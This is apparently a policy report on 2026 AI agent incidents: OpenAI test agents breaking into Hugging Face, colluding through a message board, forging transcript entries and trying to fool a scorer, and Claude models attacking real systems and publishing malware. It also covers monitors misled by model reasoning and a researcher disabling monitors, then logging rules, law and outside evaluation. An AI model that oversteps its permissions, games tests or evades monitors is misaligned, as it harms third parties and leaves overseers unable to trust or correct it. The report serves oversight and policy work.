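OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but the company had used it mainly on agents that write its code rather than on research tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, and a monitor usually does better on a case its designers have already studied.

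### What investigators could reconstruct

Hugging Face recovered a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and used AI to work out the timeline in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests.

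The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

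By matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although each should have worked alone. About 700 of them joined the attack. That is a far fuller reconstruction than most accident investigators ever get, but the records had several gaps:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate them, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
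- Most transcripts lacked small parts, and some agents had communicated through other services.
- About 7% of the transcripts, or roughly 90, contained false entries. Agents had experimented with making the record show a different command from the one they ran.

The forgeries METR found were small and easy to spot. METR found no agent that had successfully deleted evidence, but it could not rule this out. By the time OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, agents had again gained administrator control of the system that held them.

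OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's 7% figure unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received. OpenAI and METR also disagree about the agents' motives, which the records establish much less firmly than their actions. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to the test, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

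Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

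### Anthropic's unread transcripts

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests. Within a day it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake. In one case, a model accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

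The earliest of the three cases dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

This first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some others that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed the fourth case on 9 September.

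| Case | When it happened | When the company identified it | Public disclosure | Delay before identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | 9 September | About 7 months |

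OpenAI's delay came mostly from misjudging alerts, while Anthropic's came from not reading its records, as had happened with the Lion Air recorder. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. Its search took one day once it had a reason to look, so what it lacked was a routine for checking the records.

### What an agent log must contain

According to The Decoder, METR has listed the questions an investigation needs to answer, including which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether agents deceived anyone or colluded, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. To answer them, investigators need a log that identifies each agent and the exact version of its model. The log must also record the agent's instructions and permissions, each command with its time and actual result, and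 every message to another agent. Many of OpenAI's agents shared a single login for the system they misused, so investigators could not tell from the login alone which agent had taken each action.

The log should also record alerts and the staff's decisions. Without those records, nobody could have learned that OpenAI's responders had investigated the agents two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

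Some log entries should come from outside the agent's own computer. A record of network traffic would have shown that Claude reached the internet, whatever its transcript contained. In a September letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether the company had collected such records and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

To make a log tamper-evident, the company can include in each entry a hash of the previous one and immediately send the entry to a machine the agent cannot reach. If anyone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. The company could still change an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain, but if it sent the latest hash to a regulator every day, changes to earlier days' entries would produce a mismatch with the regulator's copy. The chain would not prove that the company had recorded everything.

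The developers currently hold these logs. OpenAI assembled the data that METR saw and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the cases it notes. METR also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

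Casar complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for, so nobody outside the company could test its claims about safeguards. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the malicious upload. It had said in July that it was withholding the others to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason not to publish logs, which may contain passwords or describe unfixed weaknesses. It is a much weaker reason to withhold them from an official investigator, who can examine them without making them public, as the NTSB does with cockpit audio.

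How long companies keep their logs also matters. Anthropic could find the January case in August only because it still had the transcripts, which it would have deleted under a six-month retention limit.

### Why written reasoning is weaker than a sensor reading

Investigators in both companies relied heavily on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In July, Anthropic treated this text as a direct record of why its models had attacked real targets. It said they believed the targets were part of a simulation, because the models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

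Experiments changed Anthropic's view of the run in which a model called Mythos 5 made the malicious upload. Staff restarted the run from several points and altered the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing.

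A gas sensor responds physically to the gas, and technicians can calibrate it by injecting a test gas. A model's written reasoning is closer to a self-report, because it comes from the model whose conduct is in question, and no one has a reference sample of the model's beliefs to check it against. The nearest equivalent to calibration is rerunning the model with altered evidence, which takes far more work and gives a less certain result.

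The same explanations can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested new software that reviews written reasoning after a run and found that it would have caught the other cases but missed the malicious upload, because the model's reasoning led the software to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic reports that a separate set of monitors, which can block actions while the agent is working, reliably catches this behaviour.

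Written reasoning is still worth recording. OpenAI found that its agents were very explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's scorer, and METR could hardly have traced their plans without written reasoning. It is safest to investigate when reasoning looks suspicious, but not to excuse a suspicious action because the reasoning behind it looks innocent.

### What the law requires

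The main laws for frontier developers in the European Union, California and New York mostly require reports of serious incidents, and none of them requires a complete log of what agents do in internal tests.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and asks companies to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. These duties concern models on the European market, so it is unclear how far they cover a prototype that a company never intended to release. The Act will also require automatic logs, kept for at least six months, from "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, but this rule is aimed at particular uses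 of AI, not at developers' own tests.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no such harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' forged records might qualify, but the company decides first whether they do.

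New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

These deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. OpenAI went public a day after it identified its agents, and Anthropic six days after it found its first three cases. Anthropic's April case went unread for three months, and even New York's deadline would not have shortened that delay. The laws let the company decide what its agents' logs contain, how long to keep most of them and who reads them, so a developer that never searches its logs may never find an incident to report.

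The Acid Rain Program handles the equivalent problem by specifying which readings must be taken and filling in missing hours with high estimates. A comparable rule for AI would require a log of every test of a hacking agent and treat a missing or unreviewed log as a reportable incident in itself.

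## AI companies in 2026: outside evaluators with internal access

If a rule required developers to keep and review their agents' logs, someone outside the company would still need to check that they did. Until 2026, outside evaluators saw little of what went on inside AI companies. They usually tested one finished model at a time, around its release, by giving it tasks and grading the results. Such tests show what a model can do, but not how its developer uses it or which other models the developer keeps for internal use.

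In 2025 Anthropic let METR check some of the company's reasoning as well. Anthropic had written a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, and it shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR was still assessing a document the company had written about itself. That November, METR (2025) announced that it would begin assessing whole companies at regular intervals, partly from information it requested from them.

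### The pilot at four companies

METR tried outside evaluation with internal access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents that a company uses internally operate outside its control. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

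One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. That conclusion is reassuring only if an agent's written reasoning reveals its plans. In the malicious upload by Mythos 5, the model's reasoning misled the software that reviewed it.

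METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. They found weaknesses in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

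Access also let METR compare a company's published claims with the evidence behind them. In February, Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In an updated review, METR (2026) noted that the report relied substantially on material the public could not see, such as internal tests, so an ordinary reader could not have done the same check.

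### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. He also proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

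METR's employee-like access to Anthropic began in October. Anthropic has also given Accenture, a consulting firm, a paid role in the arrangement. Earlier, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of its August report. An evaluator with an employee's access can also look for problems that nobody at the company thought to write down. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

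### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed assessment of a company was separate from these commitments and began before them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has time to prepare.

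Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. It withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received the chance to use the unreleased models. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. Its public claims about that division therefore still rest on its own reporting.

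The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or sets of tasks with answers that can be graded. The original index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, puts models and benchmarks on a single scale:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

Here a is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and models 2, 4 and 6 points more capable score 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The last two scores are almost the same, so the index needs harder tasks to separate those models. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

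METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not METR's choice of method. As Brinsa explains, different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

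The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different method. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year, and then by 19. If 5 of those 19 points came from the jump, the underlying rate was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate.

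If Ord's explanation of a one-off jump is right, later models should improve at the old rate. The unreleased models help to test this. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change looked more plausible than a single jump. Outsiders could not have run this test because they had no scores for those models.

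Based on all its evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR does not know how far it extends to open-ended work. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure in publicly available models.

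### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. A regulator who watched only compute would therefore have missed the speedup.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has exactly doubled, Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Staff told METR that they now try many ideas they would once have skipped. In informal polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

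A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page by a pseudonymous writer, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might instead have come from the same improvement in training methods that OpenAI had made a year earlier. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models such as o1, and AI agents were not good enough then to have caused that.

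METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but thinks AI has since become the main cause. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two explanations because Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure.

### What the August report left out

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

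Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

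METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public wording, "less than two", was defensible, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to the threshold, and a gap of 0.03 means very little when the uncertainty is so large. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

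In a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic has since stated that it has crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company based this on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and has said only that it is evaluating the implications. American law makes companies liable to investors for misleading statements in such filings, which gives them a strong reason to be frank. The new wording may also reflect several more months of progress.

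### What the public must take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving and details of what might slow its progress.

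Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could become a "roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR.

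His argument has some merit, because a competitor can copy a training method far more easily than it can acquire 10,000 chips. But it also implies that the public should see the least evidence when progress is fastest, which is when the public most needs it. The argument is much weaker as a reason not to show the evidence to a government body that must keep it confidential. Thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

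METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR concedes that its report is not transparent about its evidence, according to the German translation that uncutnews.ch published as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

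METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop further progress within 12 months. It reports that its understanding changed several times as it received more detail, so it is not confident in this finding. Another expert might draw a different conclusion from the same details, but nobody outside the two organisations can see them.

### The case for permanent supervision

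Bank supervisors and the NRC's resident inspectors do not need a company's invitation, and they stay in contact with the company between formal examinations. The strongest argument for supervising AI companies the same way is the speed of AI progress. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models 16 weeks after the date those models represented. At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously made in about seven months. A supervisor with a legal right to stay could also have insisted on the compute check that Anthropic dropped, or tested OpenAI's repairs.

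The longer supervisors work with a company, the more likely they are to come to share its interests or outlook, a problem known as capture. AI evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of specialists. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year after supervising it. A similar rule for AI would reduce such conflicts, but it might also discourage some of the few people qualified for the work.

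METR also notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government supervisor with a legal right of entry would not face that pressure, but it could still be captured by the companies it supervises.

A supervisor would also need to know when to act, and AI is far behind both banking and nuclear power in this respect. The NRC can grade a broken pump by how much it raises the risk of damage to the core. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration, but reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Even with access to every document, a supervisor could not have proved that the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also sets the threshold itself, and has updated it since its previous risk report. Even in banking, where supervisors had much better numbers, they acted too late on Silicon Valley Bank.

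A rule could address part of this difficulty by requiring precautions as soon as it is plausible that a company has crossed a threshold. On METR's reading, such a rule would have applied to Anthropic's models in July. It would sometimes burden developers for no benefit, but it would give them a good reason to produce better measurements.

Continuous coverage would not require many evaluators. Two and a half people for 11 weeks is about half a year's work for one person. At the same intensity, METR could cover all four companies in its pilot throughout the year with ten people. The NRC has far more resident inspectors than that. Finding ten people who understand the newest training methods without the developer's help would be harder. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. The FAA relied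 on Boeing's engineers for a similar reason.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free access to their models. This avoids the conflict of interest that led Gujarat's auditors to invent readings. Anthropic pays Accenture for its role, so Accenture has this conflict even if its staff are honest. However, METR's donors can stop giving, and METR cannot force a company to let it in. A fee on all large developers, paid into a common fund that assigns the evaluators as in Gujarat's trial, would avoid the conflict more reliably.

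### Voluntary audits and legal duties

The US federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it could damage its reputation but would not face a fine.

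State lawmakers have also taken up auditing, with audit duties for developers in Illinois and a registry of auditors in California. A duty stops a company from avoiding an audit altogether, but the result may be of little use if the company can choose a lenient auditor. A registry makes auditors easier to identify and hold to account, though it does not by itself give them the right to enter a company's offices or see unreleased models.

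The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and if those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access, which can include the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets, which answers much of Anthropic's objection to disclosure.

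However, these powers, like the Act's reporting duties, might not apply to unreleased models, such as the three that gave METR its best evidence of a lasting acceleration at Anthropic.
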